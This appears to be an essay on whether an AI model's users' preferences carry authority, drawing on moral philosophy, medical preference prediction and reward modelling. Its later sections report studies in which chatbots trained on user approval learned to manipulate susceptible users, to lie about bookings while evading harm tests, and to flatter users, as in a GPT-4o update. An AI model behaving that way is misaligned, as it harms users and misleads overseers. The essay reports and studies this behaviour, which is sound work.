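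G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso whose practical identity requires him to kill when his honour demands it. Korsgaard granted that his obligation is real in a sense, but argued that he would give up the identity if he reflected far enough. Her defence therefore depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everybody's, and many philosophers doubt that step. Mara's manager, for example, could value his own power to choose without accepting that he must respect hers.

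If the argument works, it establishes a norm that binds everyone who can reflect. That norm would hold whatever Mara picked, so a developer wouldn't need preference data to discover it and could at most use her picks to help apply it.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street thinks that reflection as such commits us to very little, and that most of a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo quotes her 2008 definition of this view, which is called constructivism about reasons. On this definition, X is a reason for an agent A to do Y because the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

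Street starts from judgements about reasons and not from bare preferences, because a judgement commits the person who makes it. Consider three claims:

1. Mara judges that she has most reason to be with her father while he is ill.
2. The hospital allows visitors only on Sundays, and she knows it.
3. Mara judges that she has no reason at all to keep Sundays free.

Mara's last judgement is a mistake by the standards of her first. Anyone who understands what a reason is can see that a reason to reach a goal counts in favour of the only way of reaching it. Mara could instead give up her first judgement, and coherence alone doesn't determine which she should keep. Street would look at which is more deeply rooted in Mara's other values. A list of preferences has no such structure. It could contain a preference for being with her father and a preference for working on Sundays without any sign that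 one should be judged by the other.

The hard case for Street is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has all the facts, and his judgements fit together perfectly. Korsgaard would say he must be inconsistent somewhere. Street denies this and accepts that Caligula would have most reason to be cruel.

In a 2009 paper, she argues that this is less shocking than it seems. Real people, including the historical emperor, have many conflicting concerns, so a perfectly coherent Caligula would be more like an alien than like anyone we know. We could still condemn him and lock him up, since we would be acting on our own reasons.

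Street thinks the alternative is worse. If there are truths about reasons that don't depend on anyone's standpoint, countless coherent eccentrics, each with different values, would be as confident as we are of having found them. She compares our confidence to that of someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the lottery. Her opponents reply that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but someone who thinks cruelty is wrong shouldn't give Caligula's values the same chance of being correct as her own. This reply relies on the moral judgements in dispute, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess those chances without some judgement about what matters.

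### The user's reasons and the assistant's

Suppose that this Caligula has an assistant and asks it which of his prisoners would suffer longest. Street's definition is about reasons for a particular agent. Caligula's judgements may fit together so well that he has a reason to torment his prisoners, but this doesn't give his jailer a reason to help. To reach a conclusion about the assistant, we need a version of the assistant premise:

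1. Caligula has most reason to torment his prisoners.
2. An assistant ought to help its user do whatever the user has most reason to do.
3. Therefore, Caligula's assistant ought to help him torment them.

Someone who agrees with Street can accept the claim about Caligula and still reject the claim about assistants. On her view, what a developer has reason to build depends on the developer's own values, and nearly all developers would judge that they ought not to help a torturer. If an assistant came to make judgements about reasons, its reasons would depend on its own judgements, not Caligula's. Moral realists, who think that some acts are wrong from any standpoint, can reject both claims. A developer therefore needn't settle the dispute between Street and the realists before making an assistant that refuses Caligula.

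Actual users are less consistent than Caligula, and there can be more than one way to make their values coherent. A landlord who enjoys frightening his tenants but spares one elderly woman out of pity could become consistent by giving up either the bullying or the pity. An assistant that aimed only to help him become consistent would have no objection to his giving up the pity, provided that this fitted better with his other values. To steer him away from the bullying, it would need a standard that doesn't come from him.

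### Why count only corrected attitudes?

Lewis requires full imagination, Street requires coherence, and Railton's idealised adviser has full information. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies correcting people's attitudes in these ways before counting them.

His example, which Sobel quotes, is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, correcting Mara's desires makes sense if they are evidence of what is good for her. But if her desires are what make something good for her, there seems to be no independent standard for the correction to bring them closer to.

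One answer is that corrected desires give more plausible results. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but said that many theories could give the same results, so a theory needs a further reason for its corrections. Lewis had suggested another answer, which appeals to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thought we do this because we assume there is an independent fact to find. He allowed that a philosopher could instead say that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and offer her theory as a replacement that keeps the useful parts.

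Sobel replies that the reason to inform people's desires is simple and doesn't assume any independent truth about what is good. A desire that rests on false beliefs is for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. He compares informing desires to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time, so that she judges only the ice cream. They can do this without knowing the answer in advance or assuming that some flavour is the right one to like. Likewise, if Mara wants the shift because she expects a quiet day at double pay, but it will be hectic and at the normal rate, she doesn't want the shift actually on offer.

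This is a good answer to Enoch where a desire rests on a factual mistake. It explains why ignorance matters while leaving the authority with the person's own desires. But it justifies only corrections that give people a more accurate view of their options, which has several consequences:

- **Sundays and Wednesdays.** Mara already has the relevant facts on both days. If she also pictures both options accurately each time, both of her wishes are for the options as they are, and Sobel's argument doesn't favour either.
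- **Vivid facts.** A patient who wants a life-saving operation might stop wanting it after watching a film of one. The film is accurate, but it is far from obvious that her new preference has more authority than the old one.
- **Whole lives.** Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't give an accurate forecast, so his own earlier doubts about comparing whole lives still apply.
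- **Cruelty.** Sobel is defending a theory of well-being, not of morality. Caligula could have a perfect forecast of his prisoners' pain, and it would show only that pain is what he really wants.

*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* (Enoch, 2010) replies to Sobel and again notes that these philosophers rarely count all of our actual responses. Subjectivists, who ground a person's reasons or good in her own attitudes, disagree about how much those attitudes need correcting. *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (Reitsma, 2026) objects to one recent theory of idealised agents on the grounds that a simpler subjectivism is available. Donald Hubin counts only what people actually want for its own sake. If Mara gets her promotion and feels nothing, he would take this as a sign that she never wanted it for itself. Enoch asked Hubin why only those desires should count.

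Connie Rosati suggested using the conditions that a person, when sober and aware, accepts as giving her desires authority. An assistant could easily do this. For example, Mara might tell it to follow whatever she decides after a night's sleep. But her choice of conditions is itself one of her attitudes, so Watson's question about what gives an attitude the last word applies to it too.

Street also has a reply to Enoch. On her view, the standards for correcting Mara's judgements come from those judgements, so nobody has to justify an ideal from outside. However, these standards allow only modest corrections. Mara can use them to discover that she has a reason to keep Sundays free, but they provide no grounds for criticising Caligula.

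### Extrapolating everyone at once

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed building idealisation into a machine. Under his proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", a very powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so helping Fred means giving him box B. Yudkowsky recognised that other cases are harder, because someone's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable, contradictory or too remote for their present self to understand.

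The main difficulty is that people's wishes may not converge. If Caligula knew more and thought faster, he might only become more effective at cruelty. The designers would then have to either let him block any plan he opposes or adopt a rule for overruling him, and extrapolating his wishes can't justify that rule. They would also have to decide whose minds to include and what counts as growing up further together, and these choices could change the result.

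Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would agree on what to want in any given circumstances. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects that book's account of how reason can criticise the things we want for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### Telling Mara's values from her habits

Mara's endorsed values still matter to her assistant. They are probably better evidence of what is good for her than her habits are, and if Street is right, they largely determine what she has reason to do. To find them, the assistant needs to know what reasons Mara sees for working the shift, and whether her choices change when those reasons no longer apply. Suppose she says she works on Sundays to pay off a loan. If that is why she chooses to work, her choice should change once she has repaid it, while a habit would probably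 continue.

| What the assistant could record | If she endorses working for the money | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Her reason, on several occasions | Much the same each time | None, or a new one each time |
| Her picks after she repays the loan | Fewer shifts | As many shifts as before |
| Her reaction to a list of her recent Sundays | She would do the same again | Surprise, or perhaps regret |
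| Any rules she sets | "Tell me first when a shift comes up" | Perhaps "Don't show me shifts on Sundays" |

None of these signs is conclusive. Mara might notice a habit and decide she approves of it. She might also find a new reason to work, such as saving for a deposit on a flat, just as the loan ends. The answers should also be dated, since people's aspirations change.

People also give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time, the participants didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing that face. A fluent explanation from Mara is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it is useful to check it against what she does when the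 facts change.

Treating every unendorsed choice as a habit also overlooks choices made under hardship. A philosophy teacher at the City College of New York reports in The Philosophers' Magazine that students often find theories of this kind better suited to well-off people with time on their hands. The obstacles these students knew were poverty, exhaustion and vicious employers. The article describes a tired, low-paid cashier who is neither compelled by addiction nor threatened with violence, yet it seems wrong to say that he identifies with what he is doing.

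Mara could be in the same position. She might take the shift deliberately, for a reason she can state, and still not endorse a life in which she has to take it. An assistant would need to ask her separately about the work and about her circumstances, preferably when she isn't at the end of a double shift. If it gave weight only to preferences that users had reflected on, it would give the least weight to people who have little time to reflect. It should also record that Mara hasn't made up her mind, and keep showing her both the shift and the visit until she has.

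## Does respect for users give their preferences authority?

Once Mara makes up her mind, she may object to an assistant that keeps checking whether the shift is good for her or whether she endorses it on reflection. It is her Sunday, she might say, and she doesn't have to decide well to be entitled to decide. This suggests another way to defend the assistant premise:

1. Mara is entitled to decide how she spends her free days.
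2. An assistant ought to follow its user's decisions about matters that the user is entitled to decide.
3. Mara has decided to take the shift.
4. Therefore, Mara's assistant ought to book the shift.

This argument doesn't assume that the shift is good for Mara. But its third premise is about a decision rather than a preference, and Mara wasn't making decisions about shifts when she chose between replies ten times.

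### Bob and Carl

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) uses two cases to explain what it means for someone's decision to have authority. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation to insert it has small risks and large benefits, but refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. A surrogate has to decide for him, and refuses the operation because Carl so clearly doesn't want it.

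Neither man gets the tube, because neither wants it. But Carl's surrogate is asking what is good for Carl, and Carl's wish is one consideration among others. It happens to outweigh the rest, perhaps because forcing the operation on him would be traumatic, or because it is good for him to shape his own life as far as he can. Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive" and Bob's "structurally decisive". Bob's refusal is like an order that only he can give, and it excludes questions about his own good from the doctor's decision instead of outweighing them.

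If a new sedative made the operation much less frightening, Carl's surrogate would have to reconsider, because one reason for following his wish would be weaker. Bob's doctor could tell him about the sedative and try to persuade him, but if he still refused, she would have to accept his decision.

Someone can therefore do what Bob wants, because he wants it, and still disrespect him. Groll imagines a doctor who treats Bob's refusal as one part of his good, weighs it against the other parts, and announces that she has decided against surgery. Bob could reply that it wasn't her decision to make. An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds three points to the score of anything Mara asks for, and books the shift because the shift then scores higher than the visit. It would have refused if it had judged the visit to be four points better for her, so it is treating her like Carl even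 when it does as she says.

Authority also differs from expertise. As Groll points out, it makes no sense to say "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it". But it does make sense to say that a demand will do no good and that we still have a reason to comply with it. If Mara's choices were only evidence of what is good for her, as Hausman holds, her assistant could disregard them whenever it had better evidence, but it can't do that if she has authority.

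This authority has limits. Bob can refuse an operation but can't necessarily demand one, since the doctor may have reasons against it that have nothing to do with his good. Groll also describes an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the company cafeteria for her employees' sake, although they all object. He expects many readers to think this is wrong, but not to object if she did it to save money. On the account he favours, Eleanor goes wrong by assuming that her employees won't use the good judgement they are capable of. Similarly, a developer could leave out a booking feature because it costs too much to build, but leaving it out because tired workers like Mara choose badly would be disrespectful. Groll doesn't explain why this is wrong even when the assumption about someone's judgement is correct, which he says would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable.

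### Opportunity without judging preferences

The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, values people's freedom to choose without assuming that they choose well or even consistently. Economists have traditionally defended markets as a good way to satisfy people's preferences, which assumes that those preferences are coherent. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues that the failures of this assumption are systemic, not just isolated errors. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he therefore proposes assessing economic systems by the opportunities they give people, because he holds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value.

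Suppose Mara can either work a Sunday shift or take unpaid time off to visit her father, and her employer then adds paid family leave. She now has more opportunity, because she keeps both old options and gains a new one. We can say this without knowing which she will pick, or whether she would pick the same on Wednesday as on Sunday. The comparison is harder if the employer adds paid leave but stops offering Sunday shifts, because neither set of options then contains the other.

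Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that opportunity takes priority over welfare on a contractarian approach, which looks for arrangements each person could accept from her own point of view. The criterion treats each person as "the ultimate authority for judging" her own interests. Godden, in a review of *The Community of Advantage*, sees a tension between that claim and Sugden's attempt to do without absolute moral values. The claim is a normative premise, and someone who thinks people often misjudge their own interests will want an argument for it.

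*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but objects that it makes too little use of psychology. This could matter in Mara's case. Forty available shifts give her more options than four, but she may feel less in control when choosing among them at the end of a double shift. If she gave an instruction to hide Sunday shifts, an assistant that respected her authority could do so, but one that only tried to maximise her options would have a reason to refuse.

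Sugden writes about markets, but his argument gives Mara's assistant a reason to tell her about the shift, the visit and the leave. It doesn't support booking the shift for her just because she will probably want it, since booking it would close off the other options before she has chosen.

### Instructions and predictions

When Mara tells her assistant, "Book me on for Sunday," she exercises her authority over her time. If the assistant only predicts that she will want to work on Sunday, she has not yet decided anything, even if the assistant is certain.

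Groll discusses a case in which Sabina secretly pays off some of her friend Ernest's debt. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against his will, but he would be very upset to find out. In another version, Ernest badly wants her help but hasn't asked, and she pays without considering what he wants. Groll thinks Sabina's attitude is paternalistic even then, because she does what Ernest wants only by luck.

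An accurate assistant does better than Sabina in one respect. Its actions depend on what Mara is like, so its accuracy isn't just luck. Medical ethicists have debated for years whether acting on what a person is like can replace that person's own decision, because doctors often have patients they cannot ask.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive recording what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

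In many countries, S's surrogate is supposed to use "substituted judgement", choosing as S would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that this decision is the right one. An algorithm could help answer the factual question, but the normative claim would still need a defence.

People are not very good at answering the factual question for each other. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to help. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their circumstances and the treatment they would want in various situations. According to *From inferring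 preferences to enabling choice*, the survey would also cover general attitudes, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. If most young women from backgrounds like S's would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that S would too.

Some critics replied that this was the wrong kind of evidence. On a strong version of the objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, decisions for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. S, for example, presumably wouldn't refuse treatment *because* most women of her age do.

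Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version called the P4. It would be a large language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would probably want. It might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most similar women wouldn't. Earp and colleagues also hope it could estimate how certain she would be, how strongly she would feel, and how she would want others to make the decision.

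### How accurate are the predictions?

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor based on machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

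This is promising, but the system would still be wrong about three people in ten. How good the figure is also depends on how common each answer is. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, for instance, a system that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals.

The Swiss models were also not language models trained on a patient's writings. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their proposal. To support the proposal, they cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes, values and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that the model in that study was given the interview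 when it answered, whereas the P4 would take in a patient's writings through training. She expects this to make the P4 less accurate, though it would take an experiment to find out.

People's preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. The paper recommends using predictions as one part of a decision without letting them determine it.

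### Does an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Some critics, including John and the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, also argue that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. Suppose a grandfather has told his family he wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. They can respect his wish without knowing his reasons.

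The grandfather example answers the claim that respecting a wish requires understanding the reasons for it. But it doesn't show that a prediction has the same authority as a stated wish. The family is passing on something the grandfather decided and told them, while a predictor would produce an answer to a question the patient may never have considered.

The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises another objection, that patients may care how others predict their preferences. A patient might not want doctors to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if the result is accurate. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the system or restrict the data it uses. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Many patients may therefore welcome a more accurate method, but this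 doesn't settle what to do for patients who wouldn't.

Marchegiani argues that if a patient's messages contain her views on the treatment, her family could read them directly and see when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If they don't, the system will fall back on patterns from other people, such as a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It would then have the same problem as the original predictor while seeming more personal. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word.

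The dilemma is less clear when the evidence is indirect. Suppose S never mentioned feeding tubes but often wrote that she dreaded depending on others. A language model might combine many such remarks better than a distressed family could. But the family can check the model's inference only if they can see the remarks, so Marchegiani's tool would be useful even alongside a predictor.

Some commentators suggest using the P4 to draft an advance directive that the person can correct and approve while she still has the capacity to decide. This addresses the problem of authority more directly than greater accuracy would, because her approval makes the prediction her own decision. When nobody can get her approval, a prediction might still help others judge what is good for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictions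 to improve decisions about patients' best interests. In Groll's terms, the predicted preference would then count the way Carl's wish does, but lack the authority of Bob's refusal.

### When hypothetical consent matters

Doctors often give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have consented if she were awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks how this could justify anything. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. Hypothetical consent also seems to drop out of the explanation:

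1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent.
2. She would consent because she wants to go on living.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living.
4. So the fact that she would consent does no work.

Enoch accepts the first three steps for the sake of argument but denies that the fourth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but someone explaining a biological effect may need to know only that the substance is soluble. Likewise, a patient might consent because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor may need to know only that she would consent.

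To find out when this matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the second patient and at least more problematic to treat the first. We can stipulate that neither would refuse if fully rational, so correcting for irrationality doesn't explain the difference. Enoch argues that the cases differ because the Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment, while the anxious patient may regard his fear as something to overcome.

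Enoch concludes that consent protects two things. One is "nonalienation", a person's interest in living according to her deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this interest, because others can ask what she would agree to given those commitments. The other is "sovereignty", having the final say. In his example, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but whether he eats it is up to him. If he asks for it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other conditions.

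A prediction about Mara could therefore help her assistant avoid working against what she cares about, but acting on that prediction isn't an exercise of her sovereignty. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you predicted perfectly that he would say yes, you wouldn't have his permission. Mara might likewise resent her assistant deciding about her Sundays without asking her.

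### What Mara's assistant may do

Doctors consider acting on predictions about S because she can't answer. Mara usually can answer, so her assistant has much less reason to act on a guess. But an assistant that asked her about everything would be of little use, and some inferences don't take a decision away from her. Enoch discusses the suggestion that we may gently wake a sleeping passenger at the last stop because she would surely want us to. Assistants can make many small guesses like this.

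| What the assistant has to go on | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A pattern in Mara's picks | Show her the shift and the visit, and draft a booking for her to approve |
| An instruction that leaves out a minor detail | Follow it, filling in the detail from her past choices, and tell her |
| A rule she has approved, such as "book any Sunday shift under six hours" | Book shifts that fit the rule, and tell her |
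| A pattern, an offer about to expire and no way to reach her | Reserve the shift, if she can cancel at no cost |
| A pattern, and time to ask her | Ask before booking |

The assistant could propose the rule in the third row after noticing a pattern, but the rule would get its authority from Mara's approval, which she should be able to withdraw. In the fourth row, the assistant uses the prediction to keep an option open for her. If she couldn't cancel, the assistant would need much better evidence, and it should be especially reluctant to act against a deep commitment, such as her promise to be with her father on his birthday.

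Authority also helps with the conflict between Mara's Wednesday request to keep Sunday free and her Sunday request to book the shift. The later instruction stands because people are normally entitled to change their minds about their own time, whether or not she judges better on Sundays. The case is harder if she told the assistant on Wednesday to ignore whatever she said on Sunday, since both instructions come from a competent adult. The assistant could remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants to lift it. If she says yes, refusing to book the shift would enforce a past decision against the person it was meant to serve, though she might reasonably have agreed to a short delay before the booking.

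Mara is entitled to decide about her own affairs. As Groll notes, I may want $100 from your wallet for my own good, but this gives me no claim to it. Mara can decide to work on Sunday, but if she tells her assistant to cancel her father's physiotherapy so that his appointments fit around her shifts, she is making a decision that belongs to him. The assistant should ask him, or whoever has the authority to decide for him if he is too ill to answer.

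## What if the system changes the preferences it learns from?

Mara's assistant has listed the shift first for months because she kept picking it. Suppose she now wants the shift more than she did at the start, and that the order of the suggestions is one of the causes. The assistant has then helped to produce the preference that it learns from and satisfies. A developer might defend it like this:

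1. Mara now prefers the shift, and the assistant gets it for her.
2. An assistant acts well if its user ends up with what she prefers.
3. Therefore, the assistant acted well, including when it changed her preference.

The same argument would defend any preference the assistant produced. If the assistant had listed the visit first all those months, Mara might now prefer the visit, and the assistant could have arranged that instead. Under Premise 2, both outcomes are successes, so the premise provides no reason to steer her one way rather than the other. Parfit's drug supplier, who creates a craving every morning and then satisfies it, is an extreme case of the same circularity.

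The argument is no stronger if preferences are only evidence of what is good for Mara, because the more the assistant has influenced her choices, the less it can learn from them about what is good for her.

The new preference still counts for something. Mara is entitled to decide how to spend her Sundays, whatever shaped her wishes. It also doesn't follow that an assistant should never affect what people want, since people value teachers and therapists partly for doing so. But a music teacher can justify her lessons by saying that her pupil asked for them, or that music is worth knowing, without relying on the fact that the pupil ended up liking music.

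### When the scores depend on what the system does

AI researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, how each action changes the situation, and a reward for every step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward. The reward function normally stays fixed.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences can change. They add a variable, θ, for her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for taking action a in situation s, which leads to situation s′, is then R_θ(s, a, s′). An action can change θ as well as s, so the person may give the same action a high score before it changes her and a low score afterwards. Anyone comparing policies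 must therefore decide which θ to score each action by before adding up the scores.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He strongly objects at first, but once he believes the theories, he wants to see more. The same numbers can apply to Mara. Suppose that each week her assistant either leaves her alone or sends messages that emphasize her career and downplay her family. After a week of messages she welcomes them, but a week without them restores her original preferences.

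| Who is judging | A week left alone | A week of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mara | 10 | −100 |
| Changed Mara | −100 | 100 |

Now compare two plans over three weeks, starting with the original Mara. Four rules for choosing whose scores count give these totals:

| Whose scores count | Always leave her alone | Always send messages | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Mara as she was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves her alone |
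| Current: Mara as she is each week | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Sends messages |
| Final: Mara as she is at the end | 30 | 300 | Sends messages |
| Unanimous: both versions of Mara | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Leaves her alone |

If the assistant plans only two weeks ahead, the current rule instead favors leaving her alone, which scores 20, over sending messages, which scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over H weeks, the totals are 10H and 100H − 200, so sending messages scores higher from the third week on. The rule's answer depends on how far ahead the assistant plans, even though nothing about Mara differs. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. A system that follows the current rule and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the original could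 ever be.

If Mara hates the idea of becoming this other person, −100 may be too mild, and perhaps she should score the first week of messages at −1,000. The assistant would then leave her alone when planning up to twelve weeks ahead, but not thirteen. And if one version of Mara may make her scores more extreme to get the result she wants, so may the other. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no natural place for it to stop. Adding the two versions' scores together also treats a point from one as worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

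### What each rule costs

The initial rule seems the safest, because the assistant gains nothing by changing Mara's mind. But it holds her to whatever she wanted when the assistant first learned about her. If the assistant had met her after the change, it would keep sending messages even if she later returned to her old views on her own. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and give the example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that a system that ties users closely to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as the world changes.

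The initial rule doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. To satisfy the ambition he has now, the assistant must push him into a life he will come to hate.

The current rule respects the person's preferences at each moment, but it rewards the assistant for making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this rule. Planning only one step ahead removes some of the incentive, since the assistant would then leave the original Mara alone. But it would also miss delayed harms. Clickbait attracts clicks at once, and readers lose trust in the site only later.

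People can often judge an experience more accurately after they have had it, which is the appeal of the final rule. But this rule also gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate, because it counts only the opinion the user holds after the assistant has changed them. In the example, the assistant would send messages even if it had only one week. Carroll and colleagues think the rule resembles the usual way of training language models, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, so a persuasive answer can win them over.

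Under the unanimous rule, the assistant may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would score the result at least as highly as inaction. Even one week of messages fails this test, because the original Mara would score the three weeks at −80, compared with 30 if the assistant did nothing. The rule protects her, but it also rules out a lot of help. For example, the assistant could not tell her how ill her father is if even one possible Mara would rather not have known.

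Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including one based on how the person would have developed without the system, and conclude that each is either too permissive or too cautious. Their most important example for justification uses the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she will once she has exercised. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be glad for Diana, yet any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. If one change is legitimate and the other isn't, the difference lies in something the scores leave out, such as whether the person came to believe falsehoods. A developer could add that information to the model, but would first have to decide that it matters.

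### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives change what a language model does. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk with users simulated by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what users had approved of and less of what they had disapproved of.

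In one setting, which closely resembles Mara's case, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action far more often. But the researchers built the good experience into the simulation, and they call this setup unrealistic.

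In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as return to drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. At that rate, an inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

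The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In one setting, the chatbot had learned to lie about booking tickets. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead.

These results show that a developer can get targeted manipulation without asking for it, as long as a few users reward it. They also count against treating a high average rating as a justification, since the average would hardly reflect what happened to the 2%. The users were simulated and the researchers chose what those users would reward, so we can't infer from the results how often deployed assistants manipulate people.

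### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In training the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

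Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that the ratings had probably made it worse. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval, but it does show a developer concluding that users' approval was not enough to justify a change.

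In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with harms that users eventually notice, as readers do with clickbait, but it could make things worse when the system changes what satisfies users. In Mara's example, the assistant began to prefer sending messages when it looked further ahead.

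### What flattery does to people's judgement

The evidence from real users is more recent. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, they did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

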